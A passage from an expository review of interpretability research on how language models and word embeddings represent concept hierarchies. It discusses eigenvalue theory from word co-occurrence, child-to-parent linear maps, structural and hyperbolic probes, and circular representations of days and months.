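Nava and Wyart prove that in any complete binary tree where the scores depend only on distance, the leading eigenvalue of a split is at least as large as that of any split further down. In the example, if we set b to zero, the plant and animal split involves only the words "plant" and "animal" and scores f(0) − f(2), or 1.80, the same as "bird" against "fish". The leading eigenvalue is the highest score that any choice of a and b can reach (for lists of length 1), so including the four lower words cannot lower it. In a tree with one more level, the same curve gives 3.36 for the split at the top, 2.71 for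 each split below it and 1.80 for each split at the bottom. The proof also covers trees in which every word has three or more children, as long as the number is the same throughout.

### Why specific distinctions are harder to see

Under this theory, the word "plant" is as far from "animal" as "bird" is from "fish", since both pairs are two links apart. The broader split has a larger eigenvalue only because it involves more words. It accounts for 20% of the total squared length of the seven vectors, compared with 13% for each of the lower splits.

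This matters for any method that starts with the largest axes, such as principal component analysis. If we plot the seven words on the two leading axes, the plants are separate from the animals, but "bird" and "fish" exactly overlap. The next two axes may not help either, because the two lower splits have equal eigenvalues, so any rotation of their axes is equally valid. One rotation puts "flower" and "bird" on one side of an axis and "tree" and "fish" on the other. A researcher looking at this axis might conclude that the model has no clear representation of birds or fish, although the plane of the two axes fully separates "bird" from "fish" and "flower" from "tree".

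Noise also affects the specific splits more. Small errors in the counts can mix axes whose eigenvalues are close together. The eigenvalues of the two lower splits are only 0.07 above the next one, 1.73, while the eigenvalue of the plant and animal split is 0.76 away from its nearest neighbour.

The specific distinction is still linear. If we subtract the vector for "fish" from the vector for "bird", the difference has an inner product of 1.80 with "bird", −1.80 with "fish" and 0 with the other five words, so this single direction separates "bird" from "fish" without any interference. The two words are 1.90 apart on this axis, while "plant" and "animal" are 1.47 apart on the axis for their split. Given equal numbers of examples, training a probe to tell birds from fish would be no harder than training one to tell plants from animals.

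Real word vectors have fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has words, so they can't keep every axis. In the experiments, the word2vec vectors keep the 2,048 largest axes for 11,735 nouns. The dropped axes tend to encode fine distinctions among a few words, so some specific concepts may be blurred or missing. Blurring a distinction is different from encoding it along a curve, and a more flexible probe could not recover information the vectors no longer contain.

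### Tests on word2vec and Gemma

Nava and Wyart searched WordNet for complete binary trees of 15 words, with three levels below the top word. Only 21 top words, including "organism" and "cognition", have enough suitable descendants. The researchers sampled up to 5,000 trees for each of the 21.

They then compared the inner products of the actual word vectors with those that f(d) predicts. Since splits on the same level are interchangeable, they compared whole groups of axes. If the columns of U are the k leading eigenvectors of the actual table of inner products, and the columns of V are those of the predicted one, the alignment is

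g(k) = ‖UᵀV‖² / k

where ‖UᵀV‖² is the sum of the squared entries of UᵀV. The alignment is 1 if both sets of axes span the same space, and averages k/15 for a random choice.

Alignment was well above the level for shuffled labels for both word2vec vectors and the whitened unembedding vectors of Gemma-2B. It was also higher than when the team shuffled only the 15 words within each tree, which keeps the same vectors and changes only their places in the hierarchy. This comparison is better evidence than the right angles between category vectors because it involves no averaging over nested lists of words.

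Gemma's agreement with the theory is more informative than word2vec's, because the word2vec vectors come from the same Wikipedia counts as the curve, while Gemma was trained to predict the next token in a much larger collection of text. But the thousands of trees under one top word share many of their words, so the test covers at most 21 separate cases. Smaller trees of seven words allow 144 top words, and for most of these the alignment was stronger than in trees with shuffled words. The alignment was much weaker in activations from the middle layers of Gemma and Llama-3.2-1B.

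The choice of words also favours the theory, because the researchers left out ambiguous ones. The theory doesn't describe where a word like "bat" should lie, or how a model uses context to distinguish its meanings.

The exact cancellations depend on symmetry, but real hierarchies are also uneven. If "bird" has many words below it and "fish" has none, swapping the two branches changes the tree, and the split between them is no longer a separate eigenvector. Nava and Wyart treat uneven trees as perturbed versions of the symmetric case, but they don't prove how far a tree can depart from symmetry before the order from broad to specific fails.

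### Statistics and function

Park and colleagues arrive at a similar geometry by deriving the right angles from what a concept vector should do in steering. Nava and Wyart derive the geometry from word counts, without assuming anything about steering.

To show that co-occurrence counts are enough to produce this pattern, they generated artificial word vectors using only WordNet distances and the fitted curve. They then applied Park's method, estimating each category's vector from a separate random sample of 70% of its words, and measured the cosine between each parent's vector and the step from parent to child. The cosines clustered near zero, as they did for Gemma, but were more scattered. Replacing each parent with a random category moved the cosines well away from zero for both Gemma and the artificial vectors.

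This shuffled-parent comparison has the same weakness as the one Park's team ran, because a random category rarely contains the child's words. In the seven-word tree, the average of the vectors for "animal", "bird" and "fish" represents the animal category, and its cosine with the step to "bird" is −0.04. If the three words were unrelated, with inner products of zero, the cosine would be exactly 0. So with complete word lists, the right angle arises because the parent's list contains the child's words, and the co-occurrence of related words moves the cosine slightly away from zero. With separate 70% samples, related words do help keep the cosine near zero. The comparison shows that right angles don't require a language model, but it is poor evidence that they come from the hierarchy in the counts.

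The two accounts can both be true, because Park's theorem describes the vectors a model would need for clean steering, and the co-occurrence counts explain how training could produce vectors close to them. A model could learn the hierarchy from word statistics and then use it.

The two accounts differ in their detailed predictions. Under Park's theorem, the bird vector has the same inner product with every word that isn't a bird, so it is no closer to "fish" than to "flower". Under the fitted curve, the cosine between "bird" and "fish" is 0.08, while that between "bird" and "flower" is 0.007. Co-occurrence therefore explains the similarity of sibling categories in Gemma, which Park's theorem does not predict. The curve also implies that a general word partly counts as a member of the categories below it. In the seven-word tree, "organism" has a reading of 0.32 on the animal vector, while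 "flower" has a reading of 0.03. Park's theorem requires these two readings to be equal. Measuring such readings in Gemma would help to decide between the accounts.

Nava and Wyart conclude that this organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". The second half goes beyond their evidence, which shows only that the geometry can arise without any pressure towards a useful function. They never steer a model or delete a direction, so they can't rule out that such pressure also acts on a transformer.

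### Attributes that cut across the tree

Gender doesn't fit into a hierarchy of "is a" relations. "King" and "queen" differ in the same way as "bull" and "cow", but the two pairs are in distant branches of the hierarchy. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri, Wyart and colleagues (2025) explain such concepts with a different assumption about word counts.

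In their model, each word has a list of yes-or-no attributes, and each attribute affects which words appear nearby independently of the others. Independent effects multiply in the probabilities, so they add up in the logarithms. If the two values of each attribute are equally common, then

log [P_ij / (P_i P_j)] = constant + γ₁ α_i1 α_j1 + γ₂ α_i2 α_j2 + …

where α_i1 is 1 or −1, depending on whether word i has the first attribute, and γ₁ is the strength of that attribute's effect. Apart from the constant, this sum is an inner product, so each attribute can have its own axis, on which word i has the coordinate √γ α_i. Suppose royalty has a strength of 1 and gender a strength of 0.25:

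| Word | Royalty axis | Gender axis |
|---|---|---|
| king | 1 | 0.5 |
| queen | 1 | −0.5 |
| man | −1 | 0.5 |
| woman | −1 | −0.5 |

The steps from "king" to "queen" and from "man" to "woman" are both (0, −1). Park's team defines a concept direction by this parallel structure.

The theory explains why the analogies still hold when researchers remove the relevant pairs, such as "king" and "queen", from the data. The remaining words still have the attribute, and together they determine the direction. In simulations, the analogies also held despite random errors in the counts and the removal of most of the vocabulary. On a benchmark of 19,544 analogies, vectors built from the logarithms of Wikipedia counts did better than vectors built from the raw ratios. The theory predicts this because the effects of the attributes add up only in the logarithm.

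In this model, the eigenvalue of an attribute is its strength times the number of words it affects. An attribute that applies to the whole vocabulary can therefore dominate a plot even if its effect on each pair of words is weak. The distinction between "bird" and "fish" strongly affects only those two words. Both distinctions are directions, but the broader one is easier to notice because it involves more words.

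Real attributes are rarely independent. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, show for a simplified network that the steps for one concept end up only partly parallel if its effect depends on another concept in both the inputs and the targets. Attributes can also be continuous, such as the time of year, and in a related theory the representations of such attributes form circles.

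### Broad distinctions first

The same quantities can determine the order in which a network learns. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018), the forerunner of this work, proposes a theory of how children and neural networks acquire categories. Its network learns to list an item's properties, for example that a canary can fly. The network consists of two matrices applied one after the other, with no non-linear step between them.

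Suppose the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Both animals can move, both plants have roots, and each item also has one property of its own. The strength of a distinction is its singular value, which measures how much the properties change as we move from one side of the distinction to the other. It is √3, or 1.73, for animals against plants, and 1 for the canary against the salmon. If all strengths in the network start at a small value ε, the network learns a distinction with singular value s in a time of about

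t = (τ / s) ln(s / ε)

where τ depends on the learning rate. With ε = 0.001, the network learns to separate animals from plants after 4.3 units of time and the canary from the salmon after 6.9. Each distinction appears quite suddenly after a long period with little change. In a network with only one matrix, the division by s disappears and the times are 7.5 and 6.9, so the broad distinction has no head start. The order comes from having two matrices, because each one grows at a rate that depends on the size of the other.

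Broad distinctions don't always have the larger singular values. Saxe and colleagues give examples in which lower-level categories differ so much from each other that the network learns them first. The word tree gives a simple condition for when the broad split is larger. If we keep only the tree's four lowest words, the split between plants and animals has the eigenvalue f(0) + f(2) − 2f(4), and each lower split has f(0) − f(2). The broad split is larger only if f(2) is greater than f(4), meaning that "bird" co-occurs with "fish" more than with "flower". If closely related words co-occurred less than distant ones, as can happen when they are alternatives to each other, the specific splits would come first.

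Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, extend the argument to models that predict the next word. They replace the list of properties with a matrix that records which words can follow each context. They trained a two-layer transformer on sentences that name an attribute and then an organism that has it. After 20 passes through the data, the model could tell contexts that fit any animal from contexts that fit any plant. It learned narrower classes, such as organisms that live in water or reproduce with pollen, between passes 40 and 200.

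Their proof uses a squared error, unlike the loss used to train language models, and assumes that the vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words. Another of their experiments suggests that breadth is not the real cause of the order. They trained an image network on four handwritten digits, with 100 images each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. The network learned the common digits first, although no digit is a broader concept than another. A broad category usually has more examples than a specific one, and that may be enough for a network to learn it earlier.

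None of these theories describes how a full transformer trains on ordinary text, which Nava and Wyart call an open problem. Observations of real training runs are partly consistent with the theories. *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) reports that GPT-2 learns early in training to distinguish classes of verbs, such as those that take a recipient and those that take a destination, and learns about individual verbs more gradually.

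*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen et al., 2026) tracks the unembedding vectors of Pythia-160M, a small open model with published checkpoints from throughout its training. The team trained probes on these vectors for 35 broad WordNet categories. Median accuracy rose from 50%, which is chance, to 87%, and all 35 categories became readable within the first 1% of training. When the team kept all forms of a word together in either the training set or the test set, the final median was still 84%. So, at least in Pythia, the words in a broad category share more than matching forms such as "dog" and "dogs". Park's experiment on Gemma could not rule out matching forms as the explanation for its result. However, the 35 categories are all broad, so the Pythia result doesn't show whether specific categories become readable later.

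He and colleagues also found that a model's predictions can lag behind its activations. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, a probe could tell almost perfectly by step 512 whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, while the model's choice of verb was still at chance. The two-layer transformer study and the GPT-2 study both use predictions to determine when a model has learned a concept. Some of the delay for specific concepts could therefore arise in the unembedding vectors, after the activations already contain the distinction. Probing the activations at each checkpoint for broad and specific categories, with equal numbers of words, would show whether specific concepts also appear later in the activations.

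## Reading hierarchies from the middle layers

The right angles in Gemma are among its output vectors, which are the same in every sentence. In the middle layers, a word's activation depends on its context, and a concept's name can be several tokens long. Researchers have looked for hierarchies there with two kinds of linear probe. One learns how a model gets from a child concept, such as Osaka, to its parent, Japan. The other is trained to find a subspace in which the distances between activations match those between concepts in a tree.

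### From a child to its parent

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Masaki Sakata and colleagues study chains such as Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia. For each link in a chain, they take one activation for the narrower concept and one for the broader one. For Osaka and Japan in Llama 3.1 8B, they use the activation of the last token of "Osaka" at layer 12 and the average activation over the tokens of "Japan" at layer 21.

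The layers in between compute the parent's activation from the child's by some function F. This function isn't linear, but the effect of a small change δ nearly is:

F(s + δ) ≈ F(s) + Jδ

Here s is the child's activation and J is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each entry of the output changes for a small change in each entry of the input. The team computes J for eight examples and averages the results, which gives a linear approximation of F:

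R(s) = Ws + b

W is the average Jacobian and b is a constant offset. Each level of each domain has its own map, so the map from cities to countries is separate from the one from countries to regions.

Reading or editing a child's activation requires knowing which part of it leads the model to "Japan", so the team runs the map backwards. An exact inverse would magnify noise. Suppose W doubles the first entry of an activation and multiplies the second by 0.01. If the parent's activation minus b is (2, 0.05), the exact inverse returns (1, 5). The second entry is now larger than the first, although it has almost no influence on the parent. A low-rank inverse keeps only the k directions on which W acts most strongly, so with k = 1 it returns (1, 0).

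The team computes a parent's concept vector by applying the low-rank inverse to the parent's activation, averaging over the examples with that parent, and scaling the result to length 1. The method also works for parents that were not among the training examples, because the vector comes from the parent's own activation.

The vectors serve for both reading and steering. To read a child's parent, the researchers choose the parent whose vector has the largest inner product with the child's activation. To steer "Paris is part of" from France to Germany, they edit the activation h of the last token of "Paris" at every layer:

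h ← h + β |h| (v_Germany − v_France)

where β sets the strength. The edit counts as a success if "Germany" becomes more likely than "France", even if some third answer is more likely than both.

### Five domains and four models

The team built hierarchies of locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, and tested two Llama and two Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They dropped every link that a model got wrong in a multiple-choice question, so that a failed reading would not just reflect missing knowledge. They also fitted and tested the maps on separate branches of each hierarchy. For locations, they fitted on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested on Asia and Africa. This is stricter than the test on Gemma's output vectors, where "dog" could help to identify "dogs".

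The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B as percentages. "Averaging" uses the mean activation of a parent's children as the parent's vector, and "SVM" is a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier.

| Domain | Reading: averaging | Reading: SVM | Reading: map | Steering: averaging | Steering: SVM | Steering: map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 41 | 55 | 68 | 42 | 58 | 67 |
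| Research topics | 29 | 36 | 52 | 5 | 20 | 35 |
| People | 47 | 63 | 89 | 10 | 32 | 65 |
| Organisations | 35 | 72 | 93 | 7 | 35 | 57 |
| Organisms | 44 | 55 | 72 | 18 | 28 | 57 |

The map did best throughout. The SVM can't predict a parent that isn't in its training data, so the researchers trained it on some of the test data, and it still did worse than the map. They chose the layers and the rank k that gave the best average of the two scores, which may inflate the map's results a little.

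### Broad steps and specific steps

These scores are averages over the levels of each hierarchy, so accuracy could still decline towards the specific end. Comparing levels requires correcting for chance, as Sakata and colleagues do in their breakdown of accuracy by depth. Their location data for Llama 3.1 8B contains 5 continents, 22 regions and 168 countries. A random guess among all the parents at a level would be right 20% of the time for continents, 4.5% for regions and 0.6% for countries. If the map scored 68% at every level, it would cover 60% of the distance from chance to a perfect score for continents, 66% for regions and 68% for countries. Equal raw scores would therefore mean that the most specific step is slightly easier to read than the broadest.

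For people, the averages are high enough to limit how much the levels can differ. This hierarchy has two steps, from person to occupation (Lionel Messi to soccer player) and from occupation to broader group (soccer player to athlete). When a plain sentence replaced the multiple-choice prompt, Llama 3.2 3B averaged 99% across the two steps, so neither step can have scored below 97%. A linear map can therefore read the specific step, with up to 31 occupations to choose from, about as well as the broad one. This is evidence against the strong claim that encodings become less linear as concepts become more specific, at least in this domain.

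Where the averages are lower, the map makes mistakes at both ends of the hierarchy. For the Chinese city of Leping, it gave the wrong country (India) but the right region. For dolphins, it gave the right order (Cetacea) but the wrong class (fish).

The data also gives broad steps an unfair advantage, because some are nearly trivial. In "Eastern Asia" and "Asia", or "automotive company" and "company", the child's name contains the parent's. The probe reads the last token of the child's name, which in these cases is the parent's name. Scores for broad levels are less precise too. The five continents have only 22 regions, and the test covers just two of the continents, so a single mistake changes the score by more than four points.

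### Reading without steering

In Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between reading and steering is one point for locations but 36 points for organisations. The two scores have different baselines, since an edit that did nothing would score close to zero. Even so, a vector can work well for reading a concept but badly for steering it. Suppose Indian cities have the activation (1, 1) and Japanese cities (−1, −1), and later layers use only the first entry to name the country. Reading with the vector (0, 1) identifies the country perfectly, but adding that vector to an activation doesn't change the answer.

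Something like this seems to happen when the researchers apply a map from one domain to another. Accuracy stayed fairly high for many pairs of domains, so some of the cues for reading a parent are general. But edits worked much less well, and for some pairs they almost never succeeded. The subspaces behind the maps also overlapped consistently less between domains than within them, as measured by the formula that Nava and Wyart applied to the axes of word vectors. A model could therefore have general signs that one concept belongs to another, yet use different directions to work out a city's country and a person's occupation.

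Edits were least successful on Qwen3 14B. With the multiple-choice prompt, they succeeded for only 12% of organisms and 28% of people, although the map's reading accuracy was 76% and 82%. Sakata and colleagues suggest that this model may not linearly encode the information that influences its answers. Results in their appendix suggest that the prompt format may be responsible instead, because success rose to 47% for organisms and 78% for people when the prompt was a plain sentence such as "Dolphin is a". The edit changes only the last token of a name, and in the multiple-choice prompt a list of options separates the name from the answer. This may give the model more opportunity to infer the parent from unedited tokens, such as "LeBron" in "LeBron James".

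The choice of vector also matters. These are the scores for Qwen3 14B with the plain-sentence prompt, averaged over the five domains:

| Method | Reading | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 47 | 57 |
| SVM | 60 | 31 |
| Child-to-parent map | 84 | 62 |

In all five domains, the SVM read parents better than averaging did but steered worse. *CLaS-Bench* similarly found that average activations gave better steering vectors for languages than trained probes did. For locations and organisms, averaging even steered better than the map. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, the SVM was better than averaging at both reading and steering.

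### Hundreds of dimensions

The rank of the inverse roughly measures how many dimensions the maps need. Averaged over domains, both scores peaked at around 150 to 250 dimensions. The researchers chose 128 for Llama 3.2 3B and up to 256 for Qwen3 14B, about 4% to 5% of each model's dimensions.

Each parent still has a single vector, so the peak is not evidence that a specific concept needs 150 dimensions. The subspace has to hold all the parents together. Distinguishing 168 countries can take up to 167 dimensions, while distinguishing six broad groups of people takes at most five. The peak also depends on noise, because a low rank discards information and a high rank magnifies small errors. Since the reported peak is an average over domains and levels, it can't show whether specific levels need more dimensions than broad ones.

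The team reports that the domains have similar shapes even though their subspaces differ. In plots, the concept vectors cluster by branch, such as Africa or Asia, and within a branch the main axes often separate the levels. Some of that separation may come from the method, because vectors from different levels come from different maps.

They compared the shapes numerically using persistent homology, which places a ball around each concept vector and grows all the balls at the same rate. As the balls grow, clusters merge and loops open and close, and the radii at which this happens summarise the shape. Two hierarchical domains typically differed by 0.3 to 2.5, while a hierarchical domain differed from a set of nouns from ordinary text by about 4.3. However, the nouns were represented by raw activations, while the concept vectors had gone through the inverse map, averaging and rescaling to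 length 1. The radii depend on scale, so this processing alone could produce much of the larger difference. A fairer baseline would put the unrelated nouns through the same steps.

### Trees as squared distances

The second kind of probe was first used to study grammar. A dependency tree links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "chef" is one link from "was" in the tree, while "store" is four links away even though it is right next to "was".

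Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for such trees in ELMo and in BERT, an early model from Google that fills in missing words. Their structural probe is a matrix B, the same for every sentence, trained so that

|B(hᵢ − hⱼ)|² ≈ number of links between words i and j

The predicted tree for a new sentence is then the shortest set of links that connects all its words. A second matrix transforms each word's vector so that its squared length matches the word's depth in the tree, which shows which of two linked words is higher.

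Since the probe learns from human-made trees, it might be learning grammar itself rather than finding it in the model. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) points out that the probe's training data contains the same trees a parser would learn from, just converted into distances. The best evidence against this worry is a control in which the probe recovers only about 27% of the links from ELMo's initial word vectors, which ignore context, compared with about 80% from the middle layers of BERT. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's explanation of the method, says only that success means the model encodes the trees in a form this probe can extract.

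Hewitt found that squared distances worked considerably better than plain ones. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) explain why in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*. Plain distances in flat space can't reproduce even a small tree, such as one where "bird", "fish" and "mammal" are each one link from "animal" and so two links from one another. If "bird" and "fish" are each 1 away from "animal" and 2 away from each other, "animal" must lie exactly halfway between them. "Animal" must also lie halfway between "bird" and "mammal", so "fish" and "mammal" fall on the same point, although they should be 2 apart.

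Squared distances avoid this if every link has its own direction at right angles to all the others. Take the tree with "organism" at the top, "animal" and "plant" below it, "bird" and "fish" below "animal", and "flower" below "plant". Put "organism" at the origin and let each link be a step of length 1:

animal = e₁, plant = e₂

bird = e₁ + e₃, fish = e₁ + e₄, flower = e₂ + e₅

The difference between "bird" and "fish" is e₃ − e₄. By Pythagoras' theorem, its squared length is 2, which is the number of links between them. The difference between "bird" and "flower" is e₁ + e₃ − e₂ − e₅. Its squared length is 4, and the path between them has four links. In general, a path of m links consists of m perpendicular unit steps, so the squared distance between its ends is m.

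In this arrangement, specific concepts are exactly as linear as broad ones. The inner product with e₁ is 1 for "animal", "bird" and "fish" and 0 for every other word, so e₁ is a perfect probe for animals. The inner product with e₃ is 1 for "bird" alone. Each category has one direction that has the same inner product with all its members and zero with all other words, as Park's Theorem 4 requires.

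Siblings are arranged differently in the two geometries, though. In the four-token example for Park's theory, the steps from "animal" to "bird" and from "animal" to "mammal" point in opposite directions, while here the steps to siblings are perpendicular. The difference nearly disappears when there are many siblings. If a parent's vector is the average of ten perpendicular child vectors of equal length, the cosine between the steps to any two of them is −0.11.

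### Flat space or curved space

An exact arrangement of this kind needs one dimension per link, which is too many for a large hierarchy. Coenen and colleagues point out that random steps would do almost as well, because they would be nearly perpendicular in a high-dimensional space. If each step has length 1 and a random direction in d dimensions, the squared length of a path of m links averages m, with a standard deviation of

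√(2m(m − 1) / d)

With 200 dimensions, a ten-link path comes out as 10, give or take about 1, and with 4,096 dimensions the error is about 0.2. A model could therefore hold a tree of tens of thousands of concepts in a modest flat subspace, with small errors in the distances.

Hyperbolic space can fit a branching tree into far fewer dimensions than Euclidean space can. One can picture it as the inside of a ball of radius 1, where a point at ordinary distance r from the centre is at hyperbolic distance 2 artanh(r). The hyperbolic distance is 1.1 at r = 0.5, 2.9 at r = 0.9 and 5.3 at r = 0.99, so the region near the edge has ample room for the lowest branches.

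Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces*, trained a structural probe that maps activations linearly to 64 dimensions and then maps the result nonlinearly into such a ball. The table shows the percentage of links each probe recovered.

| Input to the probe | Flat probe | Hyperbolic probe |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo, initial word vectors | 26.8 | 25.8 |
| Word order only | 48.9 | 45.7 |
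| ELMo, first layer | 77.0 | 79.8 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 83.7 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 85.1 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 85.9 |

The hyperbolic probe gained 2.6 to 4.2 points on activations that reflect context but nothing on the two controls, so it wasn't simply a better parser. Its advantage was greatest for long sentences and when the probe had few dimensions. The advantage disappeared when the researchers gradually reduced the curvature to zero.

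These results show that a curved probe fits BERT's activations somewhat better, but not that BERT's own space is curved. The links in BERT also vary in length, which a flat tree with equal steps doesn't allow for. Coenen and colleagues found that the average squared length of a link ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5, depending on the grammatical relation. A probe with a different distance function may fit these unequal links better for reasons unrelated to hierarchy. Chen and colleagues present non-flat geometry only as a possibility, and we would expect their curved probe's advantage at low dimensions even if the model stored the tree in a larger flat subspace. Recent work still uses flat probes. For example, *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) trains one with 64 dimensions at every layer.

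### Distances between 35,352 nouns

Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, used the flat probe to look for WordNet's hierarchy in language models. They selected 35,352 noun senses, trained a 200-dimensional probe to predict the number of "is a" links between them, and held out about a fifth of each category for testing. The correlation between predicted and true distances rose from 0.12 in the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, to 0.29 in one with 1.4 billion. It was about 0.42 in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

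Even the highest of these correlations accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in distances. Some of the correlation may come from shared words, since "dog" and "hunting dog" are close in WordNet and look alike. The same cue is available to speech models through the sound of the words, and a large one trained only on French reached 0.13 on the English nouns. The smallest Pythia model scored no higher, so shared words could explain its whole score, but they are unlikely to explain most of the larger text models' scores, which were well above 0.13.

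A low correlation doesn't imply that the hierarchy is curved or missing. Orhan and colleagues note that a model has little need to represent the distance between "dog" and "river" as precisely as that between "dog" and "cat". If word vectors exactly followed Nava and Wyart's co-occurrence curve, the squared distance between two words would be 2.79 for one link, 3.60 for two, 3.84 for three and 3.91 for four, and could never exceed 3.93. Such vectors would distinguish near relatives well and distant ones poorly. A trained probe can partly compensate by stretching the axes of the broadest splits. A probe that Orhan and colleagues trained only to place linked words closer together than unlinked ones recovered the structure of the tree better than the distance probe did.

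The correlation was highest in the middle layers, whereas Nava and Wyart found the hierarchy to be much weaker there than in the output vectors. The results may differ because Nava and Wyart compared the activations as they were, while the probe selects the subspace that best matches the tree. When Orhan's team plotted Llama 2's activations, they saw only rough clusters before applying the probe, but an arrangement that followed WordNet afterwards. The middle layers may contain the hierarchy along with much other information that obscures it.

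Grammar is one example of that other information. In the larger Llama 2 model, the subspaces for the noun hierarchy and for sentence trees had an overlap of about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two random 200-dimensional subspaces of the model's 5,120-dimensional space would overlap by the same amount. Flat space can therefore hold at least two kinds of tree with no sign that they share directions.

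With only two dimensions, the probe placed the largest categories of mammals well but could not reproduce the smaller categories or individual links. Large categories affect more of the distances, so a probe with few dimensions captures them first, as the two leading axes of the seven-word tree did. The plot is therefore not evidence that smaller categories have a more complex encoding.

The team also tested the prediction that networks learn broad categories before specific ones. A category's size did not predict when it emerged. For instance, groups such as primates and rodents did not separate before dogs and cats separated within the carnivores. This test appears to use a speech model, whose scores depend largely on how words sound, so it is weak evidence against the theory for models trained on text.

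Orhan and colleagues measured distances without editing any activations, so their results don't show whether a model uses this subspace to answer questions about birds or mammals. A higher correlation wouldn't show that either, since in Qwen3 14B the SVM was better than averaging at reading parents but worse at changing them.

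## Days, months and colours as circles and curves

The days of the week have a repeating order, so a model that encoded them along a line would have to put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that three language models place the days on a circle instead. Circles like this are the strongest evidence that some concepts need more than one direction. They also help to show whether complex shapes come from how specific the concepts are or from their order. Days are about as specific as kinds of bird, such as robins and owls, but only the days have a natural order.

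### Features that cannot be split

A two-dimensional representation may just be two one-dimensional features side by side. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates can split it into statistically independent parts or into a mixture. The latitude and longitude of places, for example, are roughly independent. In a mixture, one coordinate is zero for a sizeable share of the data. Their example is dog breed. If a labrador is (1, 0, 0), a poodle (0, 1, 0) and a beagle (0, 0, 1), the concept is only a list of yes-or-no features that never occur together. A feature that can't be split in either way is irreducible.

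Real data rarely meets these conditions exactly, so the team uses graded scores. The mixture score is the largest share of the data that any single probe reads as almost zero:

M = max over v and c of P( |v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²] )

Here f is the feature's value for a random input, v and c define the probe, and ε is 0.1. Suppose seven equally common breeds each have their own axis. A probe for one breed gives zero for the other six, so the score is 6/7, or 86%. For seven points spaced evenly around a circle, no probe gives zero for more than two of them, so the score is 2/7, or 29%. The other score is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates across all rotations. It is near zero if the feature splits into independent parts.

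Breed of dog is a very specific concept, yet in this example it reduces to single directions. The definition depends on how the values are arranged, not on their place in a hierarchy.

### Searching GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

The team searched for irreducible features with sparse autoencoders, which rebuild activations from a learned dictionary of vectors. Two dictionary vectors are enough to span the plane of a circle, but then almost every point on the circle needs both. Training penalises using many vectors at once, so the autoencoder does better by spreading more vectors around the circle and using only those near each point. Neighbouring vectors point in similar directions, so grouping the dictionary by cosine similarity should bring them together.

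In GPT-2, the researchers sorted roughly 25,000 dictionary vectors from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters, rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time, and plotted the results. Three clusters showed the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a loop. These clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combination of the two scores. In Mistral 7B, the researchers inspected about 2,000 clusters and found the days and months again, but no other obvious examples. Circles may therefore be rare, or this method may miss most of them. It looks only at two-dimensional planes, and the researchers say that most irreducible features could need more dimensions.

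The order of the points is more informative than their round shape, which alone would be weak evidence because seven unordered points that form a simplex also look like a regular heptagon from some angles. Ignoring rotations and reflections, seven points can fall around a loop in 360 orders and twelve points in about 20 million, so the calendar order of the months is very unlikely to be chance.

### Two days after Saturday

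A circle could help a model to calculate with dates. On the seven-point circle with Monday at 0°, Saturday is at 257.1°, which is the point (−0.22, −0.97). To move two days ahead, we rotate by two sevenths of a full turn, or θ = 102.9°:

new x = x cos θ − y sin θ = (−0.22)(−0.22) − (−0.97)(0.97) = 1

new y = x sin θ + y cos θ = (−0.22)(0.97) + (−0.97)(−0.22) = 0

The result, (1, 0), is Monday. The rotation needs no special rule for passing the end of the week.

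Engels and colleagues tested models on 49 such questions about days and 144 about months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the day questions and 125 of the month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 got 8 and 10 right, although its representations of days and months also form circles. When asked which day is two days after Saturday, Mistral correctly answered Monday, but Llama answered Tuesday.

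To test whether the models use the circle, the team trained a probe that maps the activation of a day's name to its point on the circle. They then moved that point to another day's position and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts, so that only two coordinates still carried information about the day. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new day's answer scored 2.58 higher on average than the original answer, which corresponds to odds of about 13 to 1. The plane from the autoencoder search, found without using these questions, gave a difference of 2.01. The plane also worked at layer 6, where the probe trained at layer 8 gave the two answers about equal scores.

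The model can therefore identify which day a question is about from two dimensions alone, but it need not find the answer by rotation. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

The evidence comes from copying part of an activation from one prompt into another. When the team copied the part that holds the result for "six months after August" into a sum such as "3 + 5 =", the model tended to output 14. Across the month questions, it output the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never a month. Results of 3 and 15 both mean March, but their copied activations led to different numbers. The order of the layers also counts against rotation, because the model combines at layer 18 the month and the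 number of months to add, while a circle of answers becomes reliably detectable only at layers 22 to 25.

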